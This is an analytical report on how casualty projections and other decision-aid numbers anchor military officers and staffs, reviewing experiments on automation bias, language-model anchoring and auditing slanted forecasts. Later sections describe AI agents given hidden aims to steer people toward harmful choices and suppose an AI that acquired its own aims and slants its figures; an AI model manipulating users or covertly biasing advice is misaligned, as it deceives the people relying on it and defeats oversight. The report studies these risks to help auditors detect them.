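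The advice was about as accurate as a coin toss and deserved no weight, but the cadets could not have known this. They switched nearly twice as often when told the source had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether it was an AI or a human made no significant difference. They responded sensibly to what the researchers told them, like the commander whose contractor misstated the software's accuracy.

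Military training may also not explain the cadets' advantage. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and people who cannot do a task have more reason to accept help. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and views of AI. But the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common, and unlike the public they had all chosen a military career. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

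### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Refusing good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tests more directly whether soldiers are reluctant to act on an algorithm's advice. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project's plans and leaves open whether participants would defer more to the AI or to human analysts.

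Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that study participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

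Neither Shereshevsky's essay nor the study's abstract gives the size of the gap, and they differ on the effect of giving participants more explanation. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanation reduced the aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap. Both descriptions could fit a gap that became too small to be statistically significant.

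People can prefer human sources and still show automation bias. Suppose participants had approved 90% of the strikes recommended by analysts and 80% of those recommended by the software, when only half of each deserved approval. They would have favored the analysts and still relied far too much on the software. The participants' actual reluctance to follow the software was not necessarily a mistake, because it may have deserved less trust than the analysts.

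The effect of explanation is also ambiguous. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data behind each recommendation. Seeing this evidence gave them less need to judge the reliability of whoever had compiled it. That could narrow the gap in approval rates by leading them to approve more of the strikes the software recommended or fewer of those the analysts recommended, but the explanation would be useful only if it improved their decisions about which strikes to approve. The same reader notes that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes. Presenting the software's advice well would not remove those differences.

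### Australian trainees and labels on a screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) tested whether soldiers would use an AI's information at all. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. They played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon, and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some clips a person approached with a rifle or a camera, and in others a person walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels that imitated those of object-recognition software.

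The labels made no significant difference to whether participants made the right decision, while the object in the person's hands often made a large one. If the results come from an ordinary logit model, they can be converted into probabilities. For the sharper clips of the approaching person, the intercept is 0.84 and the coefficient for the object is −1.72, with a rifle coded as −1 and a camera as 1. The chance of a correct decision was therefore about

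- 1 / (1 + e^−2.56) ≈ 93% with a rifle
- 1 / (1 + e^0.88) ≈ 29% with a camera

This implies that the trainees shot the person with the camera about 71% of the time. They did far better in the other series, holding fire about 94% of the time when someone walked past with a phone in the sharper clips.

An accurate label could have helped with the camera if the trainees had mistaken it for a weapon, but less so if they had recognized the camera and fired because the person kept approaching. The experiment is also too small to rule out a useful effect. Within the margin of error, correct labels could have raised the 29% to about 38% or lowered it to about 22%.

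The trainee gunners may have ignored the labels because Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels might be wrong. They could also see the scene for themselves. A commander usually cannot check a casualty estimate before the strike, so she may depend on the software more than the trainees did.

### Approvals in twenty seconds

Some press accounts from Gaza describe soldiers approving whatever the software suggested, which none of these experiments found. *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, published by Outside the Beltway, quotes an officer who recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024) also reports that officers sometimes deferred to programs that suggested targets. Sources told +972 and Local Call that Lavender had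 marked as many as 37,000 people and that about one identification in ten was wrong. If both claims are right, some 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though no independent audit has confirmed the error rate.

Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that reports of officers approving targets within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. According to the NZ Herald, Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely he is to belong to a militant group. If commanders had decided that a certain score was enough, a quick approval might reflect that policy more than the officer's own trust in the software. The commanders might still have relied on the score too much when they set the policy.

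The experiments also leave out several pressures of war, including workload. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American forces, partly with the help of AI, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have shared the work and planners could have prepared targets in advance. A survey participant also loses nothing by rejecting a strike, whereas an officer may have to find another target. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes a former senior military official as saying that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders start "demanding targets". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that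 AI targeting may move too fast for humans to check.

A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets had little chance to become complacent because they had only ten rounds and the advice was often wrong.

Grief may also change how officers see a machine. An Israeli intelligence officer said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. The officer trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. This trust is nearly the opposite of the aversion that *Black Box Warfare* reports in the same military.

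Some of the differences could make real officers more cautious than survey participants, since the officers would have to live with the deaths and might have to answer for them in court. Another reader on Schneier's blog suggested that people may also behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching. The experiments give reason to doubt that soldiers always defer to algorithms, but they cannot show how often officers in Gaza did.

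### The experiment that is missing

All three studies measured whether people accepted a classification or took a shot, but not how far their estimates moved toward another number. A choice between two answers can hide a large shift. A cadet who is 90% sure that an aircraft is friendly might drop to 60% after the AI calls it hostile. She has moved a third of the way toward the AI's answer, but she still says "friendly", so the researchers record no influence. The low switching rate at West Point therefore doesn't rule out substantial anchoring.

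The Israeli experiments came closer to the kind of numbers this report covers, because their scenario included collateral damage. But participants decided whether to approve the strike and did not estimate casualties themselves. Earlier work on the American military, which Kahn and colleagues summarize, mostly examined soldiers' trust in AI and their views on how it should be used.

No published experiment appears to have given serving commanders a machine's estimate of casualties, chances of success or days to completion and measured how much it changed their own estimates. The closest evidence comes from the Israeli analysts who received a number from colleagues or an agent, and from the pathologists who received one from software.

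A basic version would not need many officers. With projections of 200 and 1,000 casualties for the river crossing, an anchoring index equal to the wheel's would separate the two groups' average estimates by about 288. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 400, the usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference gives

16 × (400 / 288)² ≈ 31 officers per group

About 62 officers would therefore be enough to detect a pull of that size, fewer than took part in the Australian study.

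Showing that the pull was an error would take more work. Researchers could use past battles with known losses, remove the names and places, and add projections from a model whose accuracy they had already measured on other battles. If officers recorded estimates before and after seeing each projection, the researchers could compare how much weight the officers gave it with how much it deserved. A second group would need to estimate twice without a projection, to allow for the ordinary variation that complicates the pathology results. The researchers should also ask each officer whether she would still order the attack, because an anchor can shift an estimate without changing the decision, as it did with the HIV patients.

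## How a first estimate travels through a staff

A commander rarely receives a projection directly from the software. Her staff sees it first, and several officers may check it, change it or base other figures on it before her briefing. Whether their work weakens the first number's influence depends on the order in which they see it and on what else they know.

### From the software to the briefing

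The US Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, divides the planning of a large operation into seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyzes it, develops several courses of action, war-games them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one and writes the orders. Throughout, each staff section keeps updating a running estimate, its assessment of the situation from the viewpoint of its specialty. The commander hears the sections' conclusions after the mission analysis and again when she chooses a course of action.

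Under Army doctrine, the personnel section is responsible for estimating casualties, in consultation with the other staff sections. Suppose its software projects 1,000 casualties for a river crossing, and the personnel section sends that figure to four other sections.

| Section | Its part in the plan | What it knows about likely casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Estimates the enemy's strength and intentions | A good deal, from reports on the defenders |
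| Operations | Writes the plan and runs the war game | Something, from the plan and from similar attacks |
| Medical | Turns casualties into patients, beds and evacuations | Little about this enemy |
| Logistics | Plans supplies, transport and the handling of the dead | Very little |

Planners soon calculate other numbers from the first estimate. If the medical planners assume that 80% of casualties will be wounded and that half of the wounded will need a bed, 1,000 casualties become 400 beds. A logistics officer who later checks the casualty figure against the 400 beds will find that they agree, because the planners calculated the number of beds from the casualty figure. Running estimates also carry old numbers forward, like the earlier threat assessments in Bang and Liwång's experiment.

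### Review in sequence

Suppose the software's estimate of 1,000 is too low, and any officer working without the software would estimate 3,000. As the figure passes from one section to the next, each reviewer moves it 40% of the way to 3,000, which gives the incoming number a weight of 0.6.

| Reviewer | Number received | Number passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Operations | 1,800 | 2,280 |
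| Medical | 2,280 | 2,568 |

After n reviewers the estimate is

3,000 − 0.6ⁿ × 2,000

so the software's share of the final figure falls to 0.6³, or about 22%, after three. The result depends heavily on the weight. At 0.44, the pathologists' measured weight on their program, the third reviewer would pass on about 2,830. At 0.8, the index for the Israeli analysts who saw their colleagues' estimate, the figure would still be only 1,976.

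Three reviews can even weaken the first number too much. Suppose that the software deserves a weight of 0.6 against a single officer, and that everyone's errors are independent. The software then deserves 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times the weight of one officer. Beside three officers, it deserves 1.5 / 4.5, or a third of the total weight, which gives an estimate of 2,333. The chain ended at 2,568 because the second and third reviewers gave the incoming number the weight due to the software alone, although it already included earlier reviewers' evidence. As a result, the last reviewer's own estimate counts for 40% of the result and the first reviewer's for 14%, although they are equally good.

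To give everyone the right weight, the second reviewer should keep 71% of the distance and the third 78%. They could do this only if the figure came with a record of who changed it and why.

### Review in parallel

Now suppose the personnel section sends the 1,000 to all four sections on the same morning. Each adjusts it once, in the same way as before, and reports 1,800. At the briefing, the commander hears four specialists give the same number. She could easily take their agreement as confirmation, but more than half of each answer came from the software.

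The result would look only slightly less convincing if the officers privately disagreed. If their estimates were 2,200, 2,800, 3,200 and 3,800, they would report 1,480, 1,720, 1,880 and 2,120. The range shrinks from 1,600 to 640, and even the highest report is below the lowest private estimate.

Each officer was right to give the software a weight of 0.6 if it should have 1.5 times the weight of one officer's evidence. But the commander has independent evidence from four officers, so the software's weight should be only 1.5 / 5.5, or 27%, and the best estimate is about 2,455. Averaging the four reports leaves the software's weight at 0.6, more than twice what it should be.

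She could undo this if she knew how much weight the sections had given the software:

(1,800 − 0.6 × 1,000) / 0.4 = 3,000

If she guessed 0.5 instead of 0.6, she would calculate 2,600, and if she guessed 0.7, about 3,670. It would be much easier to ask the officers what they had thought before they saw the figure, if they had written it down.

### Reviewers without evidence

Both calculations assume that every reviewer has a separate reason to believe 3,000. Medical and logistics officers often have no such reason, and a reviewer who knows nothing about the enemy should leave the incoming number alone. If no reviewer has any evidence, the 1,000 reaches the commander unchanged, with several sections' approval. If only the intelligence section has evidence, the estimate should rise to 1,800 and stay there, however many sections approve it afterwards.

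Several officers may also rely on the same piece of evidence, which is harder to notice. If three reviewers all expect 3,000 casualties because they have read the same intelligence summary, their opinions should count as one. The estimate should then be 1,800, but it still rises to 2,568 because the chain of reviews counts the summary three times. Extra reviews can therefore preserve a bad first number or give too much influence to a single report that contradicts it, and a commander can't tell from the final figure which has happened.

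### What discussion adds

Officers also talk to each other, which the two models leave out. *The anchoring-bias in groups* (De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu, 2018) reports three studies of groups making numerical decisions, in which cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. The anchor influenced members' individual preferences quickly and early, and the researchers found no evidence that it distorted the information members exchanged afterwards.

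This supports the parallel model. If the number shifts each officer's view before the meeting, all four officers arrive with estimates of about 1,800, and even a fair discussion would leave the staff at about that figure.

Group discussion can reduce the effect of an anchor. In *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, people saw a high or low anchor and decided alone, then in a group, then alone again. Groups were susceptible to anchoring much as individuals were, but discussion let people move further from the anchor than they had on their own, and this shift persisted when they decided alone again. Some of it might have come from answering the question a second time.

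A group has good reason to move further than any of its members did alone. When four officers who each said 1,800 explain themselves, each learns that the other three also had grounds for a higher figure. Their combined evidence supports 2,455, but they will reach that number only if they exchange their reasons, because if they just compare answers they will find that they agree and stop there.

This may be why accountability helped in de Wilde and colleagues' studies. The anchoring effect was weaker when groups expected to justify how they reached a decision, and also when members were competitively motivated. A chief of staff can easily ask each section to explain its figure. Encouraging the sections to compete seems riskier, since rivals might withhold evidence that would correct the number.

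Discussion seems to reduce anchoring more for factual questions than for probabilities or prices. An officer who knows how many boats the engineers have can prove it to the others, but nobody can prove in a meeting that the chance of success is 70%.

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions about Switzerland several times. When students saw the others' answers, without the reasons behind them, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. A shared spreadsheet that shows each section the others' current figures would expose officers to much the same influence.

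Groups may also make better decisions without anchoring any less. *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* describes an experiment on how much stock to order before demand is known, which is the same kind of problem as deciding how many hospital beds to prepare. Groups of three anchored as much as individuals but were less prone to error. The participants had several numbers to choose from and tended to anchor on one closer to the best answer, so anchoring did less harm.

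Staffs also usually work with more than one number. Whyte and Sebenius (1997) studied this situation in both individuals and groups in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*. Later experiments with individuals suggest that a second number helps, though not always enough. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, people who saw both a low and a high anchor gave answers between those of people who saw only one, but the anchor they saw first had disproportionate influence. *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* reports that people relied more on a moderate second number when the first was extreme, and that an extreme first number then led to less extreme estimates than a moderate one did. A wildly wrong projection might therefore mislead the staff less than a plausible one if operations officers had a moderate estimate of their own.

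### Language models as drafting tools

An officer who has to update a running estimate may ask a language model to draft it, and will probably paste the software's projection into the request. If the model builds its draft around the projected 1,000, the staff section has only added several paragraphs of justification to the software's number.

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models, most of them now old, on 100 questions. Sixty followed the classic procedure, asking for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. The other 40 put an irrelevant number, such as one on a slot machine, before the question. The researchers asked each question up to 100 times per condition. They counted a question as anchored if the answers differed significantly between conditions and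 the effect was large enough, which meant an anchoring index above 0.4 for the classic questions and an average change of more than 20% for those with irrelevant numbers.

By these standards, the least anchored model, a large reasoning model, was anchored on 22% of questions, and the smallest model was anchored on the most, about 61%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did best. The best of them was anchored on a third of the comparison questions but only 5% of the questions with irrelevant numbers. None of the remedies that Huang and colleagues tried removed the effect.

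These percentages do not predict how often a model would be anchored in staff work. The researchers chose questions that brought out the effect and whose answers the models were unlikely to have learned. They also ignored the sign of the index, so a model whose estimate moved strongly away from the anchor could count as anchored.

The results of such tests depend a great deal on their design. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured anchoring in nine models while varying the instructions, the distance of the anchor, the way it appeared, the question and the treatment of outliers. This produced

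9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

versions of the test. The anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1.0. A researcher who reported only some of these versions could have concluded that language models anchor like people or that they don't anchor at all. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration of this danger and takes no position on whether the effect is real. A contractor who claims that a drafting tool resists anchoring should therefore have to say how many versions of the test it ran.

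Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, notes other conflicting results. Some researchers found less anchoring in reasoning models, while others found that it persisted in stronger models even after instructions to ignore the anchor. Jhang's own design addresses Collins's objection that following a number can be reasonable. Both conditions use the same two anchors for each question, 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributes them to a random-number generator in the first condition and to a reliable reference source in the second. Subtracting the anchoring index in the first condition from that in the second shows how far the model distinguishes between the two sources.

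A staff could run a similar test on its own drafting tool by giving it the same file twice, attributing the 1,000 to a validated casualty model in one version and to a leftover template placeholder in the other. If both drafts came out near 1,000, the tool would be giving the placeholder too much weight.

### Program managers and a missile's first budget

The closest comparison between language models and defense professionals concerns buying weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (2026), a Naval Postgraduate School project, Captain Matthew Last gave eight models a case about the Joint Common Missile, which the Pentagon canceled in 2004. Each model answered 30 times, and Last compared the 240 answers with those of 31 acquisition professionals in an earlier study.

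The program's draft plan came first in the case file and allowed 48 months for development and $108,000 per missile. An independent estimate later in the file gave 72 to 144 months and $153,000. Last counted an answer as anchored if it kept the draft's schedule and cost without adjusting toward the independent figures. By this measure, 91.3% of the models' answers were anchored, compared with 41.9% of the professionals'.

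The gap is large, but the figures need careful interpretation. Both percentages match the shares that chose the 48-month schedule, so the measure may reflect the schedule alone. The project also reports the professionals' share for that schedule inconsistently, as 42% in a table and 56.7% in the text. The 240 answers came from only eight models, and seven of them chose the draft's schedule and cost all 30 times, so the sample is closer to eight respondents than 240. The eighth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually chose the independent estimate.

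Last did not vary the first number, so the experiment cannot show that the draft plan's figures influenced the answers because they came first. The file also contained much more support for the draft than for the independent estimate, and Last suggests that the models favored the answer with more data points supporting it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could put the independent estimate first, or give some models a draft with a figure of 60 months. There is also no true cost to compare with the answers, because the missile never entered service.

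The uniformity of the models' answers may matter more to a staff than the anchoring. The professionals split fairly evenly among three development strategies, while 96% of the models' answers were for the single-step strategy that the Pentagon had approved before it canceled the missile. If four sections drafted their estimates with such tools, the commander would hear the same agreement as in the parallel model, even if the sections had never spoken to each other.

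### Adjudicators and claimed odds

Numbers also enter a plan through the war game, in which the staff plays out each course of action and an adjudicator decides whether each move succeeds. *Thumb on the scale* (Daniel Epstein, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, examines what happens when language models make these decisions. In the exercise, a scripted player proposes an action and claims odds of success. The adjudicator turns the claim into a difficulty, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, after any bonus or penalty, is at least that number. Under the fixed conversion rule, claimed odds of 60% give a difficulty of 9.

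Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine games with the same dice rolls but different methods of adjudication. Difficulty should be low when the player claims high odds, so a correlation of −1 between the two means the difficulty followed the player's claim exactly, and 0 means the claim did not predict it.

| Method | Who sets the difficulty | Correlation with claimed odds | Outcomes that changed when the same adjudicator ruled again |
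|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | A formula using the claimed odds | −1.00 | 0% |
| Semi-rigid | A model that may adjust the formula's result | −0.60 to −0.93 | 3–6% |
| Free | A model using its own judgment | −0.14 to −0.41 | 14–16% |
| Panel | The median of four models' judgments | +0.09 | not measured |

The method affected the correlation more than the choice of model did. But under the same semi-rigid instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the formula's difficulty in 93% of its rulings and Opus 5 in only 16%, so telling a model to adjust a number "where warranted" does not determine how much weight it will give the number.

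Epstein calls the correlation a measure of anchoring but warns against relying on it. Both numbers it compares come from the same response, so it is closer to a description of how the model composed its answer than to an independent check. For the rigid method, the value is fixed by definition. Epstein therefore treats the correlations as supporting evidence and gives more weight to how often outcomes changed.

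The correlation would be strongly negative even without anchoring. A player who judges the odds sensibly will claim high odds for easy actions, and a good adjudicator who never saw the claims would also give those actions a low difficulty. To measure the effect of the claim itself, Epstein would have to submit the same action twice, once with claimed odds of 40% and once with 80%.

The last column of the table suggests that adjudicators may be less consistent without a common starting number. Free adjudicators followed the players' claims less closely but contradicted their own earlier rulings more often. Epstein did not measure which rulings were right, so the more consistent method may have repeated the same mistakes. A casualty figure that every section shares has a similar advantage, since the beds, ambulances and replacements in the plan will fit together even if the figure is wrong.

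## What a biased decision aid could gain

When every section uses the same casualty figure, whatever determines that figure has a great deal of influence. The earlier calculations mostly assumed that the software was as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. Suppose instead that it consistently underestimates casualties, and that the projection of 1,000 for the river crossing should have been 1,200.

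Such a bias could have several causes. Developers might have trained the software on battles that went unusually well. A supplier might have skewed it to earn more from frequent attacks, or an enemy might have tampered with the data. More speculatively, an AI system might have acquired aims of its own in training and produce numbers that promote them. If the commander suspected nothing, the same 1,000 would shift her estimate equally far in all these cases.

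### The effect on one estimate

Casualty forecasts can be wrong by large factors, as they were in 1991, so it makes sense to measure the lean on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, half the true figure is as wrong as twice the true figure. If the commander gives the software weight w, her final estimate is

(own estimate)^(1 − w) × (software's figure)^w

If her own estimate is 400 and the weight is 0.4, an honest 1,200 would bring her to 621, and the slanted 1,000 brings her to 577. The lean has lowered her final estimate by

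1 − (1,000 / 1,200)^0.4 ≈ 7%

Her own estimate cancels out, so the reduction would be 7% whatever her initial estimate was. If the software had cut the honest figure by 20%, to 960, the reduction would have been 8.5%.

The table shows how the reduction grows with the lean and the weight. The weights are illustrative values from earlier experiments, in which researchers did not measure them on a logarithmic scale.

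| Weight on the software | Honest figure 1.2 times the one shown | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (SAGE volunteers) | 2.5% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| 0.4 (the commander) | 7.0% | 15.0% | 24.2% |
| 0.8 (Israeli analysts, for colleagues' estimates) | 13.6% | 27.7% | 42.6% |
| 1 (software's figure adopted outright) | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

### Many decisions near a threshold

A lower estimate does not necessarily change the decision. If the commander will cross only when she expects fewer than 600 casualties, she would refuse at 621 and approve at 577. But the lean changes her decision only if an honest figure would have left her estimate between 600 and 645. If her unassisted estimate matched the honest figure, it would also have to fall in that range.

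Over many decisions, the effect depends on how closely the estimates cluster around the threshold. Suppose honest estimates follow a lognormal distribution centered on the threshold. If they typically differ from it by a factor of two, a weight of 0.4 turns about 4% of all decisions from refusals into approvals. If the typical factor is 1.2, the share is about 16%. With a weight of 0.8, the shares are 8% and 29%.

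Clustering is plausible for air strikes because planners may redesign a strike until it passes. Checking the software's estimate directly against the threshold also gives that estimate a weight of 1. Under the 2003 rule, a strike with an unbiased estimate of 35 civilian deaths would have appeared as 29 and would not have needed Rumsfeld's approval.

A bias in one direction also adds up over many strikes, while independent random errors mostly cancel out. If the aid estimates five deaths for each of a thousand strikes when an unbiased estimate would be six, commanders will expect 5,000 deaths in total instead of 6,000.

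### How many results an auditor needs

An auditor can look for a lean by comparing forecasts with outcomes and averaging the errors. Assume that an honest system's errors average zero on the logarithmic scale and that it typically errs by a factor of two. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest system and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose figures should be 1.2 times higher. Where ln is the natural logarithm, the number of resolved forecasts required is

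((1.96 + 0.84) × ln 2 / ln 1.2)² ≈ 114

A full 20% cut would take about 76, and a lean by a factor of two would take only 8.

The table compares how long an auditor might wait for enough results. The errors are assumed. The rate for wars comes from the four wars the United States fought in Panama, Kuwait, Afghanistan and Iraq between 1989 and 2003.

| Forecast | Typical error | Forecasts needed | Time needed |
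|---|---|---|---|
| A division's daily fuel use | factor of 1.2 | 8 | 8 days |
| A division's daily medical evacuations | factor of 2 | 114 | under 4 months |
| Casualties in a whole war | factor of 2 | 114 | about 430 years |
| Casualties in a whole war | factor of 4 | 454 | about 1,700 years |

The last row may be the more realistic one for wars, given how far off the forecasts of 1991 were.

Forecasts for individual battles would resolve faster, but battles in the same war share causes of error. A model that overrates the enemy's army will probably overestimate casualties in most of that war's battles. If errors within a war have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of forecasts provides no more information than 1 / 0.2 = 5 independent ones.

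The auditor also sees results only for plans that commanders approve, which can make an unbiased system look biased. Suppose that three plans would each result in 1,000 casualties, and that the software is equally likely to forecast 500 or 2,000 for each. A commander who picks the plan with the lowest forecast will pick one with a forecast of 500 in seven cases out of eight. Actual casualties will then be twice the forecast, even though the software was equally likely to overestimate them.

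A good record on fuel and evacuations does not show that the software's other forecasts are reliable either. The software may have learned about fuel from years of supply records and about casualties from a few unrepresentative battles. If someone is slanting it deliberately, the good record may also be part of the deception. In the models in *A Theory of Credibility*, by the economist Sobel (1985), people become credible by consistently providing accurate information, but in some situations they benefit from exploiting that credibility to mislead. An auditor should therefore certify software only for the kinds of forecast she has checked.

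She can test for some biases without waiting for a war, but only those she thinks to look for. If the supplier also makes bridging equipment, she could enter the same plan twice, once with the supplier's bridge and once with a competitor's equivalent, keeping the enemy's strength and the weather the same. If repeated runs typically vary by a factor of 1.2, about 16 pairs would be enough to detect a bias of that size toward the supplier's bridge.

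### Experiments with slanted advice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested whether 233 people would resist AI systems instructed to steer them. Participants faced hypothetical problems, each with one best option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and rated them again. The first agent tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. These are the results for financial decisions, such as purchases.

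| Agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |

The study's abstract gives somewhat different rates of harmful switching, 62.3% for the agent with the hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral agent. The gap is large either way, at 33 or about 27 percentage points.

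The tactics barely raised the rate of harmful choices, but more than twice as many people noticed something wrong when they were used. An auditor who searched an aid's messages for flattery or false urgency could miss a system that led people to harmful choices about as often without them. It would be better to check which choices the aid's advice leads people to make.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), is much larger, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In its financial task, people divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to favor one fund, and divided the money again. A control group read cards slanted the same way. The model changed people's allocations in the intended direction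 more often than the cards did. In a task about food supplements, the results were mixed, and one version of the model strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did.

Because the control group also received slanted information, the experiment measures the advantage of a conversation over cards, not the full effect of slanted advice. It also counts how many people moved in the intended direction without measuring how far they moved, so a shift from 60% to 61% counts as much as one from 60% to 90%. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of the findings to an army.

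The systems in both studies could present arguments, while a casualty projection may be only a number on a slide, so the studies cannot supply a weight for the leverage calculation. They do suggest that people often fail to protect themselves from slanted advice when nobody has warned them about it. The poor forecasting assistant described earlier is weaker evidence of this, because its designers did not give it an outcome to promote.

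### Precise and round numbers

How software displays a number can change its influence. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from a precise anchor than from a round one. Janiszewski and Uy suggest that a precise number brings to mind a finer scale. Someone adjusting from 1,000 might move in hundreds, while someone adjusting from 1,037 might move in tens and stop sooner. FORRT lists one successful replication, from 2023.

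Software can easily print 1,037 even if its estimates are typically off by a factor of two, in which case the last two digits carry almost no information. If those digits led the commander to raise the weight she gives the software's number from 0.4 to 0.5, the software's bias would lower her estimate by 8.7% instead of 7%.

Expertise may offer some protection against overly precise numbers. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* reports five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs in negotiations over property, jewelry, cars and jobs. More precise opening offers had a steadily stronger effect on amateurs. With experts, precision helped up to a point and then backfired, because they took it as a sign of incompetence. It did not backfire when the person making the offer gave a rationale that made them seem competent. An officer might similarly dismiss a projection as precise as 1,037 but accept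 it if it came with a plausible explanation. An auditor could require the software to round its figures to the precision its track record supports.

In one of their experiments on extreme adjustments, Lewis and colleagues found that people adjusted less from an anchor after considering whether the outcome would fall within a small distance of it than after considering a larger distance. A commander who is asked on screen whether casualties will be within 50 of the projection may therefore stay closer to it than one who is asked whether they will be within 500.

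### When the commander suspects a motive

So far the commander has taken the software's number at face value. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyze messages whose receiver knows that the sender wants a different outcome. Economists call a message cheap talk if it affects the two sides' payoffs only through the receiver's response. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the true value. The more similar the two sides' interests, the more information the messages can carry.

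Suppose that true casualties are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2,000, and that a supplier who controls the software wants the commander to plan for 200 fewer than the truth. If she believed every figure, the supplier would subtract 200. If she added 200 back, the supplier would subtract 400, and so on. In the standard version of the model, where losses grow with the square of the error, only two messages can remain credible:

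- "Below 1,400", after which she plans for 700
- "Above 1,400", after which she plans for 1,700

When the truth is 1,400, the supplier would like her to plan for 1,200, which is equally far from 700 and 1,700. The supplier prefers the first message when the truth is below 1,400 and the second when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. She learns only which side of 1,400 the truth is on, however many digits the screen displays. If the supplier wanted her to plan for 500 fewer casualties than the truth, no message would be credible.

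In this equilibrium, the supplier gains nothing on average from the slant. The commander hears the first message 70% of the time and the second 30%, so her plans average 1,000, the same as the average of the true figures. Both sides lose, because she often plans for a number far from the true figure.

A fixed bias that came from unrepresentative training data would be much easier to correct. Once the auditor had measured it, the commander could multiply every figure by 1.2 and lose no information. This would be safe only if nobody changed the figures in response to her correction.

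The model assumes that the receiver knows the size and direction of the sender's bias. A commander who only suspects tampering may know neither. People also seem to discount biased advice without ignoring it entirely. Chung and Harbaugh tested a game in which an adviser recommends one of two actions and the decision maker can also reject both. When people knew that the adviser favored one action, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often rejected both. A commander might likewise cancel a sound crossing because she distrusts the software that recommended it.

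### Distrust, rival sources and implausible figures

Algorithm aversion reduces the influence of slanted and unbiased numbers equally. Giving the software only the weight its overall accuracy warrants also offers little protection. If the commander and an unbiased system both typically err by a factor of two, the system warrants a weight of 0.5. Adding the lean of 1.2 raises the system's squared error by only 7%, which lowers the warranted weight to 0.48. The lean matters far less than random error in any one decision and becomes important only over many decisions.

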